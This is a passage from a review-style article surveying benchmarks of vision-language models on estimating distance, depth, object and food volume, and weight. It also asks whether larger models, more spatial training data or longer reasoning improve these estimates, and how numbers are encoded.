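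The lowest metric scores come from videos of driving and of everyday activity filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. In *From Sight to Foresight*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how far away things were in such videos. GPT-6 Astra scored an MRA of 14.0, although it chose the right answer to 73.8% of questions about how objects were moving relative to each other. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 13.3 on distance, and 57.3 after training on about 30,000 questions of the same kinds. The videos must therefore contain enough evidence for much better estimates, but the training and test videos came from the same two collections, so the model may partly have learned the scale that goes with those particular cameras.

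### Wrong scale, wrong shape

GPT-6 Astra did much better in another test than its 14.0 suggests. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, measured depth estimates mainly in rendered scenes where they controlled the camera's movement and the objects that could serve as a scale. Astra's average relative error was 10.4%. The models could also write and run Python code, which helps with the geometry. The contrast suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how much information a scene gives about its scale, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

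Huang and colleagues then separated errors of scale from errors of shape. For each case, they found the single factor that best corrected the model's answers and measured the error that remained. For example, if the true depths are 2, 4 and 6 m and a model answers 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 m, every answer is 30% too low and the same factor corrects them all. The model has the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong.

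| Model | Relative error | After correcting the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.104 | 0.038 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.299 | 0.065 |
| Qwen, 397 billion parameters | 0.312 | 0.203 |

Gemini 4 and Qwen were about equally far off at first, for different reasons. Gemini 4 consistently made scenes too small, and rescaling each scene by a single factor removed most of its error. Its main problem was therefore absolute scale, which a single picture doesn't determine. Qwen's estimates were still about 20% off after rescaling, so it had the relative depths wrong too. This correction uses the true depths, so it helps diagnose the error but isn't a practical fix. A person using Gemini 4 could instead remove much of its error by giving it one true length, whereas Qwen would need more help.

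Part of the failure lies in estimating the scene's geometry, since models do better when given the true values. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol how far each object was along the camera's line of sight, its metric accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Supplying both the true depths and the camera's position reduced the mean error in an object's position from 0.65 m to 0.28 m. Some error remained because models still had to estimate how far to the side each object lay.

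The researchers also asked four models to plan a path through a room to a target. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of cases when it worked from the photographs, 35.5% when it worked from a map it had drawn itself, and 97.1% when it was given the true map. The other three models improved about as much with the true map. The models could plan a route well enough, so errors in their own estimates of the room were limiting their success.

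Li and Yu asked models questions about single images and gave them the true list of sizes, distances and relations. Scores rose sharply, reaching about 80 even without the image. Part of this gain comes from copying, since the list contains the answer to any question about a distance. But closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained on questions that require several steps of reasoning, while open models gained mostly on questions they could answer by looking up the list. When the models worked from their own lists instead, most did worse than with the image alone, because they relied on the errors in those lists.

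Models can also recognize a correct arrangement that they fail to produce. Wu and colleagues showed four models photographs of a scene and two drawings of it, one accurate and one with the objects moved. The models picked the accurate drawing at least 95% of the time. But when GPT-5.6 Sol saw a drawing of its own estimate and could revise it, its metric accuracy hardly changed. Revision is harder than comparing two finished layouts because the model has to change the position, size and orientation of many objects together, and the drawing contains no new measurements.

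### Matching a number to what it means in space

Part of the difficulty could be connecting a correctly perceived scene with a number such as 1.2 m. *SpaceNum* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In half of the test, the models either saw a view of a room and chose the view that would result from a command such as moving the camera forward by 1.2 m, or saw two views and chose the distance that explained the change. In the other half, they had to link pictures of arranged objects with the objects' coordinates.

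The best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with black images, accuracy fell substantially on camera movements but much less on coordinates, so part of the models' modest scores on coordinates came from something other than the pictures. In their written reasoning, several models treated any visible change between two views as a sign of a large movement, even though most objects had hardly shifted. Others gave an object on the left of the picture a small x-coordinate, although the question had defined the axes by two objects in the scene.

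Changing how the numbers were written made little difference. In seven of the models, writing them out as words changed accuracy on camera movements by at most 2 points, and using whole centimetres instead of decimal metres changed it by between −2.0 and +4.5 points. Replacing the photographs with plain points or boxes clearly improved how well the models read off coordinates. If the splitting of numerals were the main obstacle, rewriting the numbers should have helped more than simplifying the pictures. For the open models tested, extracting the layout from the image was a bigger problem than the form of the number. The evidence is limited because the models chose from a list of options instead of writing numbers, and because the test included no leading closed model.

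## Estimating volume

Estimating the volume of a box means multiplying three length estimates, so their errors combine. This makes volume harder than length for people and measuring software as well as for models. For a box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, small relative errors add up:

$$V = abc, \qquad \frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{\Delta a}{a} + \frac{\Delta b}{b} + \frac{\Delta c}{c}$$

A single mistake about the scale of a picture often makes every length wrong by the same factor $s$, which makes the volume wrong by $s^3$. If someone judges every side of the 30 × 40 × 120 cm box to be 10% too long, the diagonal comes out 10% too long, at 143 cm, but the volume comes out 33% too large, at 191.7 litres. The diagonal would get an MRA of 0.8 and the volume 0.4, although both come from the same three estimates.

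| Error in every length | Estimated volume of the 144-litre box | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|
| 30% too short | 49.4 litres | −66% |
| 10% too short | 105.0 litres | −27% |
| 10% too long | 191.7 litres | +33% |
| 30% too long | 316.4 litres | +120% |

In the depth tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 4 was off by 30% on average, mostly because it made scenes too small. If every length were 30% too short, the estimated volume would be about a third of the true volume. Estimating a volume to within 10% requires getting the scale shared by all the lengths right to within about 3%.

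Independent errors in the sides partly cancel, so if each is about 10%, the volume is typically off by √3 × 10%, or about 17%. The diagonal is off by only about 9%, because it depends mostly on the longest side. Estimating the 30 cm side at 33 cm adds less than 1 cm to the diagonal but 14.4 litres to the volume.

Most objects are also less regular than a box, and a photograph shows only their near side. To estimate the volume of a loaf of bread, a person or a model has to assume the shape of its back and underside.

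### Counting the blocks in an object

A benchmark from October 2026 avoids the problem of physical scale by measuring volume in blocks. It contains 100 objects, each made of 10 to 15 connected cubes of the same size and drawn from two opposite sides. The benchmark tested twelve open VLMs with up to 35 billion parameters, plus GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers each answered one question per task, so a human score of 76.7% means 23 right answers out of 30.

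The table shows four of the thirteen tasks. The last column gives the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | People | Best model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of blocks | 76.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Whether the object fits in a given container | 73.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Number of different colours | 83.3% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Number of blocks of each colour | 93.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |

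The first task is a pure volume estimate, and the best model barely beat a program that always gives the same number. All four closed models scored below that program, at 13% to 31%. The models' answers were not far off, but the totals vary so little that always giving the middle value would be wrong by only 1.04 blocks on average, compared with 0.82 for the most accurate open model. A small error on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out the volume from the pictures.

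On the container task, the best models scored above the uncertainty range for people's scores (55.6% to 85.8%). The task needs only the object's length, width and height. A model can sort these dimensions from smallest to largest, do the same for the container and compare them in order, as Gemini 3 Flash did in one of its written explanations. Written reasoning raised the open models' average score from 58.8% to 72.6%. Without the pictures, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters fell from 79.2% to 57.2%, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion fell from 76.0% to 50.0%.

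### Why the colour counts fail

An answer to the last task is right only if the count for every colour is right, but the individual counts were poor too. For colours present in an object, the open models gave the exact count 32.5% of the time and overcounted 52.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B reported an average of 14.9 blocks per object, when the true average was 11.4. The researchers suggest that models may count a block twice when it is visible from both sides, but they did not test this directly.

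Qwen counted the same blocks much more accurately when each was drawn as a separate flat square. Its share of fully correct answers rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and in most of the remaining mistakes it reported a gold square as yellow. With gold and yellow treated as one colour, the share was 89.8% for the flat squares and 6.0% for the objects. So Qwen can count coloured squares, but not blocks that partly hide each other and appear in two views. Asking about one colour at a time raised the open models' share of exact counts only from 32.5% to 33.2%.

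The language model nevertheless received enough information from the pictures to count the blocks. The researchers trained a probe on another 800 objects, using the vectors that Qwen's vision encoder passes to its language model. The probe got every colour count right for 65.0% of the test objects, compared with 3.0% for Qwen. The probe was a small nonlinear neural network, so it may have done the counting itself.

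The probe also had 800 solved examples to learn from, while Qwen had none. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen's language model on the same 800 objects and left the vision encoder unchanged, its score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. As with the number comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues, training on the task closed most of the gap, though the score was still well below people's 93.3%.

Qwen learned to count but did not learn to use its counts in other tasks. After fine-tuning, it correctly named the most common colours 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time from its own counts given as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The open models also did not add up their counts to find the volume. Their answers for the total number of blocks matched the sum of their own colour counts for only 4.0% of objects, about what chance would give.

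### Longer reasoning and missing pictures

Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B got the total number of blocks right 37.4% of the time on average when they answered at once. This fell to 20.7% with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and 19.8% with up to 4,096. But reasoning with the 4,096-token limit raised their accuracy on the number of different colours from 49.0% to 58.6%. A model can list colours one by one in text, but to find the volume it has to work out how the two views fit together.

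Of the 65 written explanations the researchers read from seven models, 44 led to a wrong answer. In 42 of those 44, the model had misread the picture. The open models often repeated earlier steps instead of correcting the mistake, and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

But the harm is smaller than the drop in accuracy suggests. The starting score of 37.4% was only slightly above the 34.0% from always giving the most common answer, so part of the drop may have come from reasoning moving the models away from a good default guess. The limit of 4,096 tokens was also low, since the models that did well in the arithmetic tests by Kreitner and colleagues used at least 5,000 on a single calculation.

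A default guess can be right more often than an estimate made with pictures. GLM-4.6V-Flash, another open model, answered the volume question correctly for 22.2% of the objects when it had the pictures. Without them, it answered 10 every time and was right for 34.0%.

The researchers also wrote a multiple-choice version of the volume question to check the test format. It listed five options in order of size and always put the correct one in the middle. The open models' accuracy was 39 percentage points higher on this version, on average. Gemma 4 31B scored 78.0% with the pictures. Without them, it chose the middle option every time and scored 100%.

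### Food in photographs

Research on estimating volume from ordinary photographs mostly concerns food, because calorie counts depend on portion size. Many alternatives to VLMs first reconstruct the food's 3D shape and then calculate its size.

In *Size Matters*, Vinod, Coburn and colleagues (2026) used a program that builds a three-dimensional shape from one photograph. Such programs don't give real size, so a blueberry can come out as large as a pumpkin. A second network therefore estimates the ratio of the food's real volume to its reconstructed volume, and each length is multiplied by the cube root of that ratio. If the ratio is eight, every length doubles.

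A later paper, *Not Your Stereo-Typical Estimator* (Vinod, Coburn and colleagues, 2026), skips the reconstruction. Its network receives two photographs taken from different positions and a sentence that names the kind of food and gives its average volume. The table compares both methods with OpenAI models that received a single photograph and had to reply with only a number. Each paper used 102 test foods from the same collection of scans.

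| Method | Average relative error | Average error in millilitres |
|---|---|---|
| Average volume for that kind of food | 202.9% | 134.9 |
| GPT-4o | 153.8% | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o, given the food's name | 63.3% | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 | 198.8% | 92.4 |
| GPT-5, given the food's name | 53.9% | 90.6 |
| Shape from one photograph, then size | 35.8% | 59.1 |
| Two photographs and the average volume | 22.5% | 48.0 |

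Giving GPT-5 the food's name cut its relative error by almost three quarters but left its error in millilitres nearly unchanged. This can happen because a few large overestimates of small foods can dominate the average relative error. For example, an estimate of 60 ml for a 10 ml piece of carrot is 500% too high but only 50 ml off. The name probably kept GPT-5 from greatly overestimating small foods and did little for large ones.

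The two specialised methods had the advantage of training on about 530 foods from the same collection as the test. When Vinod and colleagues trained the two-photograph method only on a separate collection of general objects, its error on the foods rose to 178.9%, or 96.1 ml. That error is no better than GPT-5's in millilitres, and as a percentage it is much worse than GPT-5's when given the food's name.

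Chen, Vinod and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit-Scale 3D Reconstruction for Multi-Food Volume Estimation from Monocular Images*, compared GPT-5.2 with three leading entries in a competition. The test had only 24 foods in 10 scenes, with plates and cutlery in view but no object of stated size. All three entries used the same program to reconstruct the shapes and differed in how they found the scale:

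- One assumed a standard plate size and compared each food with the plate in the image. Its average error was 46%.
- One also reconstructed the plates and cutlery and used their usual dimensions. Its error was 31%.
- One estimated depth in metres from the photograph and corrected it with typical plate and cutlery sizes from the web. Its error was 21%.

GPT-5.2 had an error of 34%, so reconstructing the shape first does not guarantee a better estimate. It was within 5% on the pizza and the fried egg but 77% off on the carrot stick, and it was closer than the best entry on 8 foods. With only 24 foods, the difference between 31% and 34% means little.

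### Estimating weight

A food's weight depends on its density as well as its volume, which adds another unknown. Liao and Li (2026), in *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs*, asked five leading models, each set to its minimum amount of reasoning, to name the foods in 100 photographs of cafeteria dishes and estimate the weight of each in grams. The average error, as a share of the average food's weight, was 34.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.3% for Claude Fable 5. These figures cover only the foods the models identified, which made up 61% to 72% of the total weight.

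In an earlier study that Liao and Li cite, trained nutritionists were off by 41% and other people by 53%. That study used different dishes and a different error measure, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people find this task hard too.

Liao and Li then trained a small network to do the weighing, with Gemini 3.5 Flash supplying each food's name, its position in the picture and a likely range for its density. The network divides the picture into 576 patches and estimates the share $o_{n,p}$ of patch $p$ that belongs to food $n$ and the height $h_p$ of the food there. The weight $m_n$ follows from the volume $v_n$ and the density $\rho_n$:

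$$v_n = \sum_p o_{n,p}\, h_p, \qquad m_n = v_n\,\rho_n$$

This method had an error of 23.7% on the same 100 dishes. Liao and Li then tested which parts of the method mattered on a set of 502 dishes. Setting the height to the same value everywhere, so that only the area counted, raised the average error from 16.7 to 17.9 grams. Removing Gemini's information about what the food was and where it was raised it to 34.4 grams. That information helped far more than the height estimates, so much of the improvement over the VLMs probably came from learning typical weights for particular foods. The method still underestimated heavy portions, since a picture taken from above shows little of a pile's height.

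In *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), even the best models struggled to get below an average error of 50% on packaged food, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of ingredients in a picture rose. The paper suggests that the cause is the lack of an object of known size.

VLMs' calorie estimates from photographs can depend very little on the amount of food. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026), Nakagawa and Yamamoto had 26 VLMs estimate the calories on meal trays before and after people had eaten. When at most 5% of the calories were left, the estimate after the meal was typically still 39% to 83% of the estimate before it, depending on the model. Subtracting the second estimate from the first would therefore greatly understate how much people had eaten.

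### Measuring with two cameras

The most accurate result for food volume comes from a method that measures depth without using priors about food. In *Reference-Free Food Volume Estimation from Egocentric Stereo Video*, Kumar, Vinod and Zhu (2026) used glasses with two cameras a known distance apart. That distance provides the scale that a single photograph lacks. The wearer walked around a plate twice, once looking from higher up and once from lower down. A program then computed depth from 40 pairs of frames, combined the results into one surface, closed it where the food met the plate and calculated the volume inside.

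Kumar and colleagues checked their volume estimates by lowering each food into water. The average error was 9.1%, with individual errors ranging from 12.8% too low for a honey bun to 5.7% too high for a long sandwich. The test covered only five foods, with one recording each, and neither the food nor the plate moved. The researchers did not test a VLM on the same recordings, so the 9.1% cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 34%.

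They replaced the two-camera depth with estimates from a model that judges depth from single images. In the example they show, the model placed an apple two to three times too far away. Estimated lengths grow in proportion to the estimated distance, so the apple's volume would come out 8 to 27 times too large. The depth estimates from different positions also disagreed so much that the program could not build a closed surface for any of the five foods.

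## Whether larger models close the gap

The best volume estimates in the last section came from two cameras a known distance apart, without a language model. Developers of language models have more often tried making the model larger. According to the common explanation, this does not improve estimates of magnitude, distance or volume.

A "larger" model can have more parameters, train on more data, or write more reasoning before it answers. A new version usually changes all three at once, so the fairest test of parameters compares different sizes within one family. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with comparing across versions. On elementary number tasks, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 82.2%, while the older Qwen2.5 with 72 billion scored 80.5%. But the smaller model wrote about ten times as many tokens per answer (3,091 against 316), so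 longer reasoning, better training or both may explain the result.

### Parameters and written numbers

The 29 tasks in that test include adding up lists of numbers, finding averages, counting items and picking out the largest value. A program generates new problems for each test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two Qwen families.

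| Parameters (billions) | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 21.6% | 50.2% |
| 1.5 or 1.7 | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| 3 or 4 | 45.5% | 82.2% |
| 7 or 8 | 61.6% | 82.4% |
| 14 | 63.5% | 86.8% |
| 32 | 73.2% | 84.4% |
| 72 | 80.5% | – |

Larger models handle written numbers better, but the gains shrink as models grow. Qwen2.5 gained 40 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and 19 points between 7 and 72 billion. Qwen3's scores were almost flat from 4 billion parameters upwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.3% with access to tools. Without them, its accuracy over the whole benchmark, which also includes harder puzzles, fell by about 17%.

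The same levelling off appears when a model has to work out positions from text. *Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models explore maps of city blocks drawn as grids of 20 × 20 cells. A model saw only the cells around it at each step, and afterwards answered questions about directions, distances and routes. Accuracy rose quickly from small to medium-sized Qwen models and then hardly changed in larger ones. It was also nearly flat across successive versions of Claude from 3.7 onward.

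Changing the model's notes made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.2 answered 20.0% of the distance questions correctly when it had only the raw record of its exploration, and 81.7% when it had an ordered list of the places it had passed, which took up only about half as much memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 95.0% correctly from the raw record. Current models can therefore work out distances from text, and GPT-5.2 was limited mostly by the form of the information.

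### Parameters and pictures

*ReVSI*, the rebuilt video benchmark, includes three model families with both a small and a large model. The first four columns of the table show MRA, and the direction column shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Distance | Object size | Room size | Counting | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 40.1 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 52.3 | 69.0 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 |
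| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65.0 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 34.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 54.6 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 60.6 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA-Video, 7 billion | 1.4 | 52.5 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-Video, 72 billion | 29.6 | 59.3 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 24.8 |

The larger model in every family scored 6 to 28 points higher on distance and room size, which contradicts the claim that scale does nothing for metric estimates. The gains on object size were smaller, and Qwen3-VL improved by only 1.4 points. Counting improved a little, but all six models stayed below the baseline. Direction improved in one family and got worse in the other two.

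LLaVA-Video's distance score rose 28 points from its small model to its 72-billion-parameter one, but the larger model was still 10 points below a program that always gives the same distance. The small model was wrong by at least half on nearly every question. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) reports a similar rise among small Qwen3.5 models, on the part of VSI-Bench that uses one collection of room scans. Their MRA for distance was 0.00 with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.21 with 2 billion and 0.46 with 4 billion. A constant answer scores 0.32 on the whole of VSI-Bench. Much of the early gain probably comes from learning to reply with a plausible number of metres, which a model has to do before it can measure anything.

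Larger models were also not reliably better at detecting that an object was missing. When every frame showing the object was removed, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly answered 0 in 34.7% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter version in 50.5%. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 14.7% to 9.1% with the larger model.

On the block-counting benchmark in the last section, the effect of model size depended strongly on the task. Between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 gained 18 to 42 points on six of the thirteen tasks, including judging whether an object fits in a container, counting its colours and matching it to a flat projection. On the other seven, its score changed by at most 6.4 points. Both Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored near zero at every size on counting the blocks of each colour.

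The two families differ most on the total number of blocks, the closest of these tasks to a volume estimate. Qwen3.5 gained 6.4 points and Gemma 4 gained 26.8. But the best model on this task beat a constant guess by only 6 points, so even after its large gain, Gemma 4 was at most 6 points ahead of that guess.

In Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, the vision encoder and the language model both grow with model size. Beyond that, almost all the growth is in the language model. Probes recovered quantities such as the total number of blocks about equally well from the encoders of small and large models, but the larger models answered more accurately. This suggests that part of the improvement comes from larger models making better use of what the encoder supplies, though the colour counts show that they still miss much of it.

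Parameter counts can also be misleading, because mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token. The Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters averaged 43.1% over the thirteen tasks, while the ordinary model with 27 billion averaged 46.8%.

### Judging whether an amount has changed

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer the strongest evidence that model size is irrelevant. It adapts a classic test from child psychology. The model is shown a video of someone spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw, reshaping playdough or pouring liquid into a different glass, and must say whether the amount is the same, greater or smaller. The amount stays the same in half of the 384 videos and changes in the other half. Six people answered 98% of a sample correctly, and guessing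 gives 33.3%.

Across 112 vision-language models with 1 to 76 billion parameters, the logarithm of model size explained 1.9% of the variation in accuracy when the amount stayed the same and 23.9% when the amount changed.

The first figure is weak evidence about size, because models can answer "same" correctly without using the video. When blank white images replaced the video, models answered "same" in 85.7% of the cases where it was correct. With the real video, they were right only about 60% of the time. Accuracy on those videos therefore depends heavily on how biased a model is toward one answer.

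The second figure is more informative. Larger models noticed real changes more often, which is some evidence that scale helps. But models that did better on one half of the videos tended to do worse on the other, so part of this gain may come from a weaker preference for answering "same".

Scoring the videos in matched pairs removes most of this problem, because a model gets credit only if it is right about both. Random guessing would get 11% of pairs right, and 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision got more than a third right. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so these results can't be attributed to size or any other particular cause. The 112 models also come from many families, and differences in training could hide an effect of size that would be visible within a single family.

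### More spatial training data

A better case for scale comes from training data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2025) collected about 8.5 million questions with answers, mostly about spatial reasoning. Roughly half came from existing collections, and the team generated the rest from three-dimensional scans of real places. They trained several open models on this data without changing the models' design.

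The training raised InternVL3's score on VSI-Bench from 42.1 to 68.8 for the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 33.0 to 63.7 for the version with 2 billion. People score 79.2. After the training, the smaller model scored 21.6 points higher than the larger one had before it.

Model size still mattered, especially after the training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the larger InternVL3 model led the smaller one by 5.9 points before the training and by 12.1 points after it.

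Some evidence suggests that the models learned something general. InternVL3-8B's score rose from 28.0% to 43.3% on MMSI-Bench, a test with questions handwritten by experts, although people score 97.2% and guessing scores 25%. The models also passed the researchers' checks for memorised answers and other shortcuts.

However, the trained model lost 4.3 points on one of the eight benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B, which started from a higher level, gained only 6.9 points on VSI-Bench and scored lower on three of the others. Cai and colleagues also saw the gains level off as they added data, and suggest further progress may need a different approach.

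VSI-Bench is a poor test of such training, because training questions built in the same way can share its errors and uneven answers. *ReVSI* tested several specially trained models, though not those from Cai and colleagues, on both the original benchmark and the rebuilt one. The table shows the average score before and after this training.

| Model after training | VSI-Bench | Rebuilt benchmark |
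|---|---|---|
| VST-7B | 32.6 → 65.2 | 32.6 → 46.4 |
| VLM3R-7B | 36.3 → 60.9 | 30.8 → 50.1 |
| SpaceR-7B | 37.7 → 43.5 | 33.9 → 30.5 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 135,000 examples | 30.6 → 50.7 | 23.7 → 40.5 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, 820,000 examples | 30.6 → 53.8 | 23.7 → 40.9 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the amount of data, since they differ only in the number of examples. The first 135,000 examples added 16.8 points on the rebuilt benchmark, and the next 685,000 added 0.4. Within that average, the object size score rose from 46.8 to 53.1 and the distance score fell from 45.3 to 40.0. *ReVSI* concludes that the quality of the data limits these models more than the quantity. That is plausible, but it is based on a single small model that saw 16 frames of each video.

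The training also made the models worse in a way the averages don't show. When every frame showing the object was removed from the video, no specially trained model correctly answered 0 in more than 8.1% of cases. VST-7B did so in 1.1%, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was trained from. The training had taught these models to report objects whether or not the video showed them.

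Distance is the exception. VST-7B improved from 15.0 to 52.6 on the rebuilt distance questions, and VLM3R-7B improved from 1.5 to 61.6. Both are well above the baseline of 40.1, and VLM3R-7B is slightly ahead of InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters. VLM3R-7B has an added component that supplies three-dimensional information, so its improvement doesn't come from data alone. Still, suitable training brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a distance score that LLaVA-Video did not reach with 72 billion.

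### Longer reasoning

More reasoning can substitute for parameters when the problem is already in text. Srivastava and colleagues varied how much reasoning they let models write on the hardest part of their benchmark, which contains logic and planning puzzles. Weak models gained 24 to 44 points, while OpenAI's o3, which was already strong, gained less than 4.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 puzzles on grids written as text. The task is to draw a line from a start to an end point while obeying rules, such as passing through every dot or keeping two colours apart. Models that reasoned at length were three to five times as accurate as those that did not. But the best of them, OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, solved 16.0% of the puzzles, while people solved 98.0%.

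Size made a modest difference in this test. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters solved about 11% of the puzzles, so nearly four times the parameters added about 5 percentage points, though those models also differ in training. Making the models move one step at a time made their reasoning up to five times as long, and letting them undo moves made it up to ten times as long. The extra text did not bring them closer to the right path, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the hardest puzzles. The puzzles involve no units or lengths, so they test whether a model can keep track of a layout, not whether it can estimate.

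Asking models to reason step by step about distances on the city maps had mixed results. It raised Claude 4.5's accuracy from 75.0% to 81.7%, left GPT-5.2's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged, and lowered Qwen-3's from 73.3% to 60.0%. Asking for several solutions and a comparison between them worked better for Claude and Qwen-3, raising their accuracy to 90.0% and 78.3%.

The results are worse with pictures and video. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on number and length, and made no clear difference on volume and size. Showing 16 frames instead of 3 did not reliably help either. Cai and colleagues tried three ways of training models to write out spatial reasoning, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. None of these reliably beat training on plain questions and answers. Longer reasoning in the last section's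 block test lowered accuracy on the total number of blocks but raised it on the number of colours.

A plausible reason is that the text a model writes can only build on what it has extracted from the picture. If it reads a distance of 1.2 m as 0.9 m, it may do the geometry correctly and still be 25% off.

### The newest models

*Ropedia Xperience 2*, from November 2026, includes three families of open VLMs and closed models released at different times. The table shows the share of correct answers on distance and on depth.

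| Model | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 17.9% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 28.6% | 81.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 19.0% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 14.3% | 80.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 13.1% | 56.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 72 billion | 20.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 91.6% |

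All three open model families improved on depth, by 11 to 17 points, with about ten times the parameters. On distance, two improved and one got worse. The closed models also improved unevenly over time, with the depth score rising by 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra and the distance score by less than 10.

The contrast is real, but three things exaggerate it. The first is the question format. Only 84 of the 500 questions require a number, and these are almost certainly the 84 about distance. Most depth questions seem to need only a word or a choice, and *Ropedia Xperience 2* doesn't report what score guessing would get. If guessing got half of the depth questions right, 65% would be a poor result and 92% a good one.

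The tolerance is also strict. A distance counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value or within 10 cm, whichever is more generous, and there is no partial credit. On gaps of more than a metre, a model that was always 20% off would score 0% here but 60 out of 100 on MRA. A model could therefore cut its typical error from 50% to 15% without scoring any higher. Finally, with only 84 distance questions, the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 23 correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28 could easily be chance.

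Tests that give partial credit show more progress. In the room-layout test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on metric accuracy, and it had the smallest depth errors in the scenes that Huang and colleagues rendered. But the newest models still seldom get within 10% of the true value, the accuracy a person might need to decide whether a sofa fits.

Newer versions do not improve on every task. *CityToolVQA* (Yu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used questions about city scenes photographed from low-flying aircraft. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, both with 27 billion parameters, correctly answered 7.3% and 6.7% of the questions about the distance between two objects. Programs that locate the objects and calculate the geometry from depth data raised the accuracy of ten open VLMs on numerical questions by 12.7 to 36.9 points, but those programs had measured depth, which the models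 did not.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI models solved problems in 2026 that had been open for decades. Many of the proofs use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a model that makes a mistake gets an error message and can try again. It gets no such signal when it misjudges the width of a room, and nothing in its own text can correct the mistake.

These results don't isolate the effect of parameter count either, but they make weak arithmetic or weak reasoning an unlikely explanation for a leading model's errors about distance. The errors more likely arise in estimating lengths from the image. That fits Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra planned routes far better with the true map than from photographs.

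The effect of size alone on the strongest models remains untested. In the comparisons above, the largest open models with a smaller version have 72 to 78 billion parameters. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement between them came from parameters, training data or longer reasoning. A developer could isolate the effect of size by training one design at several sizes on the same data, then testing each on the same photographs with the same limit on reasoning.

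## Changing how numbers are encoded, trained and measured

If one part of a model causes its trouble with quantities, changing that part should help. Researchers have tried changing how numbers are encoded, which mistakes training penalises most, and where the lengths in a calculation come from. The experiments on encoding mostly use small models and test exact arithmetic more often than estimation.

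### One vector for the whole number

An ordinary tokenizer turns 120 into one or more vocabulary entries, none of which has a built-in link to a value. An alternative is to calculate a vector from the number's value. A program finds each numeral in the text, replaces it with a single number token and combines that token's embedding with the calculated vector. To write a number, the model predicts the number token, and a separate output layer converts the hidden state into a value.

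*xVal* (2023) describes the simplest version. The model learns one vector for the number token, and the program multiplies that vector by the number. The vector for 121 is then slightly longer than the one for 120, so close numbers get close vectors. Layer normalisation can erase a vector's length, so the program first scales every number to between −5 and 5. If the largest number in the data is the box's volume of 144,000 cm³, the program divides every number by 28,800, and 120 becomes 0.0042. Kreitner and colleagues object that this severely limits the range and precision of the numbers a model can handle.

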